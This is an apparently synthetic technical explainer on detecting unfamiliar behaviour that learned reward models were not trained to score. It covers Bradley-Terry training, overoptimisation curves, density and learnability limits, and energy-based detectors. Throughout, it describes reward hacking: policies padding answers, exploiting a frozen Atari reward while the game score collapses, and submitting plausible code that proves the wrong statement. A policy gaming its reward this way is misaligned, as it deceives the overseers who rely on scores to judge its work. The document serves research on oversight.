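# Anomaly detection for learned reward models: recognising behaviour they were not trained to score

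## How reward models are trained and why unfamiliar behaviour misleads them

In reinforcement learning, a system called the policy produces some behaviour, such as a move in a game or an answer to a question. A reward function gives that behaviour a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Video games already keep score, but there is no ready-made score for a helpful answer or a fair summary. Developers therefore collect human judgements of such behaviour and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Its predictions then serve as the reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described this as separating what the policy should achieve from how it achieves it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from DeepMind.

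A reward model returns a number for any input in the right format, including kinds of answers that no annotator ever judged. The numbers for those answers may be meaningless, but they look like any others. Anomaly detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, is the family of methods for noticing such inputs.

Reward models are one kind of scoring model. Others include safety classifiers, which estimate whether a text is harmful, and judge models, which are language models that a developer prompts to grade an answer. Developers are changing which kinds they use. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced the single-number reward model with one that grades answers in writing against a rubric, using the policy itself as the grader, and that Kimi K3 ranks candidate answers through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. For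 tasks with a checkable answer, such as code with unit tests, developers can use the checker instead of a learned score. But the single-number reward model is still the default among learned reward models, and its training is the simplest to follow.

### Learning a score from comparisons

People are bad at handing out consistent marks and better at saying which of two things they prefer. So an annotator sees two responses, *a* and *b*, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo rating system in chess, connects that choice to a score *r*:

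$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(r(a) - r(b)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices probable. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the response the annotator chose. The penalty is 0.05 if the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the other, and 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower.

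The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) imply this in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* when they note that the training objective constrains only relative scores. Since the two responses in a pair usually answer the same prompt, the zero point can also differ between prompts, so a response that scores 4 on one question isn't necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. This makes it harder to detect anomalies by looking for suspiciously high scores.

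The comparisons also constrain the function only near the responses that people compared. Elsewhere, its values depend on how the network extrapolates. Leike and colleagues point out that networks with the usual piecewise-linear units extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data, so the estimated reward tends towards plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs instead of returning to a moderate value.

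### Why optimisation leads away from the data

With the reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy π to raise its score, usually with a penalty for drifting from the policy's starting point. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, where *x* is a prompt and *y* a response:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

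The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference policy's, and β sets how heavily this movement is penalised. A cruder way to use the same reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose best-of-*n* selection picks the highest-scoring of a thousand answers. Of these, 990 are ordinary and receive roughly accurate scores. The other ten are odd in ways the comparison data never covered, and five of them score much too high and five much too low. The top scorer will almost certainly be one of the five scored too high, so selection will nearly always return an odd answer even though only 1% of the sample is odd. The five scored too low do no harm here and go unnoticed. Reinforcement learning applies the same selection pressure repeatedly,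 each time starting from the policy the last update produced.

Unfamiliar inputs are an occasional nuisance in most of machine learning, but training a policy against a reward model selects for them. The policy may come to favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, concludes that good accuracy on the original distribution therefore guarantees nothing about accuracy on the new one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, calls the difference in prediction quality between the two distributions the reward-model generalization gap. Developers typically report accuracy on held-out comparisons from the original distribution, but many reward models still generalise unreliably to unfamiliar inputs.

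Length is the standard example. Suppose longer answers were always better among those the annotators saw. The reward model will then probably learn to score length highly, and the policy can keep adding words well past the point where they help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions policies that wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

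Their experiment measured the general effect. Human labels are expensive, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-*n* followed

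$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and under reinforcement learning it followed *d*(α − β log *d*). (This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty above.) On the first formula the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and by twice that distance the policy is no better than before anyone optimised it. They settled on the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000.

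If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, some of the selection would be wasted on noise, but the gold score would still rise. Instead it fell, and Gao and colleagues expected that most of the decline came from answers outside the proxy's training distribution. They inferred this from the shape of a curve and did not measure how unfamiliar the winning answers were.

Their results also cast doubt on the KL penalty as a safeguard. In their setup it had the same effect as stopping training early, since the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. That distance is also a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed in ways that matter, because a harmless change of style can increase it a lot, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly and barely increase it.

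More comparison data helps, slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived and tested a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence the developer allows. Since *K* should keep pace with log *M*, ten times as many comparisons buy only about 2.3 extra units (nats) of safe movement. The proof assumes that comparisons carry no information at all about responses outside the compared set, which is harsher than reality, because real reward models do generalise. Even so the law fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

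### Reward hacking and the frozen Atari reward

In such cases the policy ends up reward hacking, which means gaining a high score from a flawed reward without doing what the reward was meant to capture. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess and so switches off its own vision. The term covers both hand-written and learned rewards. Reward hacking is hard to recognise from the outside because a loophole and a brilliant solution can look alike at first. Leike and colleagues give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

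*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gave the clearest early demonstration with a learned reward. Its normal method trained the reward model and the game-playing policy side by side on nine Atari games. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and provided up to 6,800 labels over 50 million steps of play. In most runs the annotator was a program with access to the real game score, so the labels were clean.

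They then froze the finished reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than one trained while the reward model was still learning, although a finished reward model ought to give better feedback. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy did far worse, and the reward model's score rose dramatically during training while the game score collapsed.

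Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when feedback was frozen. When labels keep coming, an exploit appears in the clips once it is common enough, the annotator marks it down, and it stops working. It is less clear how much of the failure is due to unfamiliar behaviour. An appendix describes a more mundane weakness: the reward model matched the true score less well over short stretches of play, and a policy could exploit badly timed rewards.

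Fresh labels therefore help, but they take human time and arrive in batches. In the Atari runs with human annotators, new labels came in about every six hours, and the policy trained without new human correction in between. Repeated retraining also changes which behaviour is familiar to the reward model. In the loop that *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses, the current policy generates the data for the next reward model. Between batches, it would help to know when the reward model is scoring behaviour unlike what it was trained on.

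### The proposal to detect and defer

In 2016, before the Atari result, Amodei and colleagues called for models that perform well on new data where possible and otherwise detect that they are performing badly, so that the system can act conservatively or ask a person. They named anomaly detection as one of the relevant tools. Their main example was speech recognition, where a model trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions. They classified this as a problem of distributional change, separate from reward hacking.

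In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) treated this problem as "inductive ambiguity identification", a term from an earlier agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. The question is how a system can recognise that its training data leave the right answer open. They retell an old parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It learned to tell bright photographs from dark ones instead, because every Soviet tank had been photographed in sunshine and every American one under cloud. A better classifier would notice that its training set has no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about them.

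In "Knows What It Knows" learning, one formal scheme they discuss, the learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data ("tank type matters", "brightness matters"). It answers only when all of them agree, and otherwise outputs a special symbol that sends the case to a person. Under its assumptions it makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions. But those assumptions are severe, because one hypothesis in the set has to be correct and efficient algorithms exist only for simple sets of hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues also note that the new data may depend on the system itself, as when the Soviets learn of the classifier and start disguising their tanks. This is the most important difficulty for reward models, because a policy in training adapts to its reward model in much the same way.

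In 2018, Leike and colleagues wanted reward models that stay accurate on states the policy has never visited, but they saw no principled way to get them. As a fallback, they suggested either training on a much wider range of cases or using out-of-distribution detection to hand unfamiliar cases to a human operator. They said that the uncertainty estimates of the day were not good enough for reliable detection.

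### What a detector consists of

A toy detector for the length problem, with invented numbers, shows the parts that every method needs. A developer uses the answers that annotators compared as the *reference set*, the examples that count as familiar. She uses the word count as the *representation*, the form in which the detector receives each answer. The reference answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, so a new answer's *anomaly score* is its distance from 200, divided by 60. She sets the *threshold* at 3. Her *response* when an answer scores above the threshold is to withhold the reward and send the answer to a person.

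An answer of 900 words scores 11.7 and triggers the alarm, while one of 230 words with three invented citations scores 0.5 and passes, because a word count contains no information about citations. A richer representation would help with that, but it would also pick up differences that have no bearing on quality. The choice of reference set matters as much, because behaviour is only unfamiliar relative to a particular set of examples. If the developer had used last month's policy outputs instead, and those answers were already padded, 900 words might have looked ordinary.

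Papers on detection most easily leave out how to respond to a detected anomaly, though Amodei and colleagues already treated this as a separate question. A person may not be available to consult in time, and when the output is complicated, it may be unclear what to ask them.

### Measuring detectors and uncertainty

A detector's recall is the share of target cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of normal cases it flags. Suppose the targets are 100 bad answers among 10,000. A detector that flags 80 of the bad answers and 495 of the 9,900 normal ones has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Even with these rates, only 14% of the 575 answers it flags are bad.

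Both figures depend on the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing one. It is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal case, so 0.5, or 50%, is chance. Suppose three anomalies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three normal cases score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The anomaly scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. But a threshold high enough to avoid flagging any normal case still misses one anomaly in three, and this miss rate is more useful than AUROC when false alarms cause serious problems.

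Scores meant as probabilities are well calibrated if they match success rates, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by score and average the gap between mean score and success rate, weighting each bin by its size. If 60 answers average 0.90 and 80% of them are correct, while another 40 average 0.60 and 55% are correct, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A well-calibrated model can still rank answers poorly. If 70% of the answers in a set are correct, a model that scores every answer 0.7 has a calibration error of zero but does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

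Calibration also holds only for a particular population of answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor of FuturixAI calibrated a judge on 1,024 labelled answers to maths problems, froze the calibration, and used the judge to train a small language model. On the answers the small model produced during training, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, about half that of the same underlying judge model read in the ordinary way. But when they trained only on problems that the small model mostly failed at the start, the judge's average score was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct.

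Uncertainty in a reward model's predictions has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real disagreement in the labels. If 100 people compare two jokes and split 50 to 50, the right prediction is 0.5, and asking another thousand people will not change it much. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. Suppose nobody has labelled anything like a certain pair of answers, and two reward models are trained on the same comparisons from different random starts. One predicts a 0.95 chance that the first answer is preferred, and the other predicts 0.05. A few dozen labels on similar pairs would resolve this disagreement. The average of the two predictions is 0.5, the same as for the jokes, so anyone who sees only the average cannot distinguish the two cases.

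## Why unfamiliar behaviour and wrongly scored behaviour are not the same

A detector measures how much an answer differs from a reference set, but the developer wants to know whether the reward model's score for that answer is wrong. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score is wrong if it places the answer incorrectly relative to other answers to the same prompt.

Suppose annotators have compared thousands of answers to school mathematics questions, nearly all in ordinary prose and algebra. The policy now has to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². Here are four answers it might give.

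| | Rightly scored | Wrongly scored |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A standard proof by induction, 150 words long, gets a high score. | The same proof, padded to 280 words with restatements, gets a higher score than the short version. |
| **Unfamiliar** | A drawing in text characters shows a square growing by L-shaped layers of 1, 3, 5 and 7 dots. No annotator ever saw a proof by drawing, but the reward model gives it the high score it deserves. | A page of code for a proof-checking program looks rigorous but proves a different statement. It gets the highest score of all. |

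An anomaly detector can help only with the code. It will probably flag the drawing too, which wastes a reviewer's time. If a flag lowers the reward, it discourages a good idea instead. The detector will pass the padded proof because annotators saw many 280-word answers.

The padded proof exploits the length bias described earlier, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces to longer responses being over-represented among those that annotators chose. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as other features that reward models can favour. All of these are ordinary features of the training data, and the reward model learned from that data to overrate them. If the policy keeps padding its answers, they will eventually be long enough to look unfamiliar, but by then it will have been receiving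 undeserved reward for some time.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, drew the same distinction for image classifiers and measured how much it matters. They knew which dataset each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect detector that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. They counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught across 27 test sets and two networks. Even when the unfamiliar images showed objects the classifier had no label for, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were distorted or adversarially altered versions of familiar ones.

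How often a detector raises false alarms depends on the kind of novelty. A classifier with no label for frogs can't classify a frog correctly, so flagging a frog is always right. But when Guérin and colleagues brightened ordinary test images by a factor of two, one classifier's accuracy fell only from 94% to 80%. A detector that flagged every brightened image would raise false alarms on four out of five. Reward models are closer to the second case, since a reward model can score a new kind of answer correctly.

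The same classifier also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on, even though these were as familiar as any input could be. When Guérin and colleagues removed such images from the reference set of one simple detector, its average recall of errors rose from 75% to 77%, while precision (the share of flags that were real errors) stayed at about 68%. A developer could similarly exclude the comparisons a reward model still gets wrong after training from its detector's reference set.

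### Familiar in what respect

Almost every answer longer than a sentence is new when compared word for word, so "unfamiliar" only means something once somebody has decided which differences count. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a photo collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the photos show dogs, a model that learns how common each breed is will give a typical dog breed a probability of 0.0005 and a typical cat breed 0.05, a hundred times higher. A model that records only the species will give dogs and cats equal probability, and a horse a low one. Someone looking for horses needs the second model, but the photos alone aren't enough to decide which model to use.

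An anomaly detector that uses a coarse representation can miss the difference that matters. In an online discussion, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, one participant proposed shutting down a factory robot whenever a compression model trained on factory scenes fails to compress what the robot sees. If the robot opens an emergency exit, the daylight outside won't compress and the robot stops. Another participant replied with a harder case, in which somebody installs a new machine with some AI of its own. The robot has never worked alongside another AI, but the machine may look enough like ordinary factory equipment to compress well.

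### Density changes with the representation

Many detectors flag an input as unlike the training data when a model of that data gives it a low probability density. Density is probability per unit of some scale, so changing the scale changes the density.

Let *x* be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, and no value is more unusual than any other. Now record *y* = *x*² instead. No information is lost, because *x* is just the square root of *y*, but squaring crowds the small values together and spreads the large ones out. To get the new density, divide the old one by the rate at which *y* changes with *x*, which is 2*x*:

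$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|dy/dx|} = \frac{1}{2x} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{y}}$$

The case *x* = 0.01 now has density 50, and *x* = 1 has density 0.5. A detector that flags the 5% of cases with the lowest density can't single out any cases using *x*, because they all have the same density. Using *y*, it flags every case with *x* above 0.95, but using *z* = 1 − (1 − *x*)², which is just as reversible, it flags every case with *x* below 0.05.

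Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that changing how inputs are represented can reorder a perfect density model's ranking of them from normal to strange. They assumed continuous inputs and a density above zero everywhere in a convex space. For any continuous function whose values stay above some positive minimum, a reversible change of representation can make the density of every input equal the function's value for that input. Any ranking given by such a function can therefore be produced by some representation. Requiring the represented data to follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, doesn't solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, for any normal point and any outlier in the interior of the space, a reversible change can swap their densities while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was.

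Le Lan and Dinh argue from the principle that, with unlimited data, the verdict on an input should not depend on which reversible encoding the developer used. One could reject this principle and say that choosing a good encoding is the developer's job, but much of the detection would then depend on the encoding, and the developer would need a reason for choosing it. They come close to this view themselves, since they ask for the prior knowledge behind such a choice to be made explicit.

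The proofs apply directly to a reward model's internal features, which are vectors of continuous numbers. Text is different because each text has a probability instead of a density, and relabelling texts doesn't change that probability. But a version of the dog-breed problem remains, because if people can phrase a correct answer in a thousand ways, each phrasing gets only a small part of the probability. Le Lan and Dinh also mention tokenisation, the way a language model cuts text into pieces, as an arbitrary choice that affects the result.

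These failures happen in practice. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) describes how the image model Glow, trained on small photos of animals and vehicles, gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than its training photos. A detector that flags low likelihood would have missed the house numbers. The paper proposes flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low, which catches some of these cases, but that test also fails on Le Lan and Dinh's swap.

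A better remedy is to divide the density of normal data by the density of a "background" distribution that describes what anomalies might look like. Changing the representation rescales both densities by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. Suppose the background density in the example above is 2*x*. At *x* = 0.01 the ratio is 1/0.02 = 50. In terms of *y*, the normal density there is 50 and the background density is 1, so the ratio is again 50. But the developer has to guess how anomalies are distributed.

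Li and colleagues show why this guess matters even in one dimension. In their example, normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. An accurate density model of the normal data scores values far below 0 as anomalous, though anomalies almost never fall there, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the normal data far below 0 ranks larger values as more anomalous and reaches 0.92, the best possible AUROC.

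### What a detector can learn from familiar examples alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm that sees only familiar examples can learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. They consider a whole family of situations, each pairing a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one. Detection is learnable for the family if one algorithm satisfies

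$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[ R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h) \right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

in every situation *D*. Here *S* is a sample of *n* familiar examples, *A*(*S*) is the detector the algorithm builds from it, *R* is the expected loss from mistakes, and *H* is the set of detectors the algorithm can choose from. In words, the algorithm has to approach the best available detector as its sample grows, at a rate that holds across the family.

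If the family includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial *H*, because the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can overlap. When both can produce the same input, the best decision depends on how often each one does so, and familiar examples contain no information about the unfamiliar distribution.

Detection can be unlearnable even when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions do not overlap. Suppose the familiar examples lie at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a new one arrives at 0.25. It may belong with them, or the unfamiliar distribution may occupy exactly that gap. Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is unlearnable under fairly mild conditions on *H*, including a limit on its flexibility that ordinary neural networks meet. For fully connected networks of sufficient size, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs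 is finite. Answers with a maximum length are finite in number, but there are so many that a guarantee of success with enough data is of little use at any real sample size.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can remain impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap and the required sample size may differ from one situation to the next. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The positive results come from stronger assumptions. If a gap wider than some known distance τ separates familiar from unfamiliar data, a detector can accept whatever lies within τ of a familiar example and flag the rest. It never misses an anomaly, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as examples accumulate. If the familiar data also fit inside a region of known size, one sample size is enough for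 every situation. Similar guarantees hold without the gap if one of the two densities is smooth enough.

A policy in training fits these assumptions poorly. A standard language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so its possible outputs always overlap, strictly speaking, with those of the reference set's source. Training also changes the policy in small steps, so there is no reason to expect a gap between the answers annotators compared and the ones the policy produces next.

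The theorems concern worst-case guarantees, so a particular detector may still work well on particular data. Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the results to detectors measured by AUROC and advised against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends an earlier proof that, for nearly any test based on a single number, some different distribution produces the same values of that number in exactly the same proportions. The test can't tell the two distributions apart, however much data it has. The word-count detector described earlier has this blind spot, so it passes invented citations in answers of ordinary length.

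### Detectors that answer a different question

Many detectors reuse an existing model, usually a classifier, instead of modelling density. Li and colleagues argue that these methods measure the wrong thing. Some check whether an input's internal features lie far from those of the training data, and others check whether the classifier is unsure which label to give. Neither property is the same as coming from a different distribution.

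One network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and was then shown dogs. Telling those three apart doesn't require learning what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A detector based on distance between features scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. The opposite mistake occurred when ordinary photos containing several objects made classifiers unsure, although nothing about the photos was unfamiliar. Across 14 larger image models, a standard confidence-based detector set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

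Detection improved only slowly with scale. To estimate the best possible performance of a feature-based detector, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with their largest model, it fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard test. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Adding an "anything else" category helped detect only things similar to the examples used to train it. When those examples were cups and skyscrapers, the detector recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but missed hamsters and mice.

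Part of this criticism matters less for reward models, because the developer only needs to know whether to trust an answer's score, not which distribution the answer came from. Flagging a photo with several objects in it is a false alarm if the goal is to detect novelty, but a classifier is also more likely to get that photo wrong. The dogs labelled as trucks remain as much of a problem, because the input is unfamiliar and the model is confident but wrong.

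A different definition of out-of-distribution would also avoid the difficulty. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, mentions one that covers any input the model cannot, or is not meant to, generalise to. Every flag would then be justified by definition, but building the reference set would require already knowing where the model fails.

### Whether errors cluster in unfamiliar regions

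Detectors can still be useful if scores are wrong more often on unfamiliar answers than on familiar ones, but we can't tell from theory whether they are.

A reward model might score 10,000 answers, 1,000 of them unfamiliar. If it misjudged 30% of the unfamiliar answers and 5% of the familiar ones, it would make 300 and 450 errors respectively. A perfect novelty detector would then catch only 40% of the errors, but the answers it flagged would still be worth reviewing because they would be six times as likely to be misjudged as the rest. If the error rate were 5% in both groups, reviewing the flagged answers would find no more errors, on average, than reviewing the same number chosen at random.

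There are reasons to expect wrong scores to be somewhat concentrated in unfamiliar behaviour, since comparisons constrain a reward model only near the answers that people compared. But results from image classification suggest that the overlap between unfamiliar inputs and errors depends on how unfamiliar the inputs are. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gave each image one score for familiarity and another for confidence in the label, and accepted only images that passed a separate threshold on each. Specialised familiarity scores helped considerably when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but little when they were similar. The reported benefit is somewhat inflated, because one of the paper's two measures uses the correct answers to choose the best pair of thresholds. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure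 Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect novelty were generally worse at detecting errors than methods designed to detect errors. A high AUROC for distinguishing new data from old is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch wrong scores.

The error rates also change during training with a reward model. A policy that loses reward for unfamiliar answers can still earn it from familiar answers that are scored too highly, so a detector that works may push the policy towards those answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a similar effect, in which correcting one bias of a reward model redirects the optimisation pressure to others. In the mathematics example, a policy that can no longer earn reward from the irrelevant code can still earn it by padding its induction proofs to 280 words.

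## Detecting unfamiliar behaviour from the reward model's own scores

The detectors that need the least computation use only the numbers a model already outputs. They require no extra training and no access to the model's internals or training data, so they suit developers who can only reach a reward model through an interface. The two standard ones, softmax confidence and the energy score, come from image classification. Both have a serious flaw when applied to reward models, because reward models are trained on comparisons.

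### Two scores borrowed from image classifiers

An image classifier outputs one number, called a logit, for each label it knows. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The simpler detector flags the image if the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, is low. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, credit the idea to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016). The detector often fails, as with the dogs that a classifier confidently labelled as trucks.

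The energy score uses the same logits but skips the conversion to probabilities:

$$S = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j}$$

The largest logit dominates the sum, so *S* is roughly that logit with its sign reversed. An image that gets a low logit for every label has a high energy, so the detector flags it. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed this for ordinary classifiers in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. In one of their examples, a classifier trained on animals and vehicles was given a familiar photo and a picture of a house number. Its softmax confidence was 1.0 for the familiar photo and 0.99 for the house number, too close to tell them apart, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

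With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence also accepted 51% of unfamiliar images across six sets, while energy accepted 33%. Average AUROC was only slightly higher with energy (91.9%, against 90.9% with softmax confidence), and it was lower on two of the six sets. Text classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022), a classifier that sorted users' requests by intent gave high softmax scores to both familiar and unfamiliar requests, and energy separated them better.

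To use either score on a reward model, treat the two responses in a comparison as two labels, with their scores $r_0$ and $r_1$ as the logits. The maximum softmax probability is then the Bradley-Terry probability of the favoured response, and the energy score is

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\right)$$

### The 2023 baseline

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tried this on deberta-v3-large-v2, a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They used Summarize From Feedback, a collection of English texts, each with two summaries and a human judgement of which is better. The reward model had trained on this dataset, so English pairs counted as familiar. To make unfamiliar pairs, they machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, one language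 at a time, and averaged the results.

| Translated part | Ranking accuracy | Calibration error | Energy AUROC | Unfamiliar pairs accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% | – | – |
| Prompt | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Summaries | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% | 60.2% |

The last column follows the convention of Liu and colleagues' image tests, but LeVine and colleagues label it only as the false positive rate at 95%. If they meant the opposite convention, a detector that caught 95% of the translated pairs would also flag 60% to 72% of the English ones. Either way, the detector is weak, even though any language-identification tool would detect the change.

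Even a perfect detector of translated summaries would have helped little. The reward model misranked 27.7% of the English pairs and 34.3% of the pairs with translated summaries. In an equal mix of the two, someone who reviewed every translated pair would check half the data and catch 55% of the errors.

To vary the distance from the training data more finely, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When each word had a 25% chance of being changed, part of a sentence about saving a relationship became "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". As the damage to the summaries increased, accuracy fell before confidence did, so the reward model was overconfident close to its training data. Further from that data, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on unaltered English.

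Good calibration on text far from the training data offers only limited reassurance. LeVine and colleagues concede that the human verdicts may not hold for heavily scrambled text, and a well-calibrated model can still be useless for ranking. Overconfidence on text closer to the training data matters more, because a policy in training moves away from that data in small steps and reaches this region first. Translation had about the same effect as a 15% chance of damage per word, which also falls in the overconfident range. LeVine and colleagues suspect that pre-training on many languages had taught the model to represent French and English text similarly.

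Scrambling the prompts reduced accuracy less than expected, even when a prompt consisted entirely of random words. This reward model was apparently ranking many summaries while making little use of the text they summarised.

Energy detected scrambling more easily as the scrambling became more severe, and it did better than softmax confidence. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on a current reward model. The closest recent evidence comes from a benchmark that tested a safety classifier and included neither energy nor maximum softmax probability. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that the classifier's own output flagged none of a set of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, whereas the classifier combined with a distance-based detector flagged 98.4% of them.

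### The constant that training leaves free

Bradley-Terry training, as explained earlier, fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. To see what that does to the energy score, take any reward model *r* and add an amount *c*(*x*) that depends on the prompt *x* and not on the response:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

The added amount cancels in every comparison between responses to the same prompt, so *r* and *r*′ predict the same preferences and have the same loss on any set of comparisons. Their energy scores differ:

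$$S' = -\log\left(e^{r_0 + c(x)} + e^{r_1 + c(x)}\right) = S - c(x)$$

Suppose one reward model gives two responses the scores 2 and 1. The preference probability is 0.73 and the energy is −2.31. Another model scores the same responses 7 and 6, which leaves the preference probability at 0.73 but lowers the energy to −7.31. If a detector flags energies above −5, it will flag the pair under the first model but not the second, even though both models fit the comparison data equally well. Adding a freely chosen *c*(*x*) to the scores for each prompt could make the energy score rank prompts from normal to strange in any order.

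*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calls these scores "indefinite", since even infinite data would not determine which version training returns. The constant can vary with more than the prompt, because the proof in *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) allows it to depend on anything that the responses to a prompt have in common. If annotators only compare French answers with French ones and English with English, the loss does not fix the general level of the French scores relative to the English ones.

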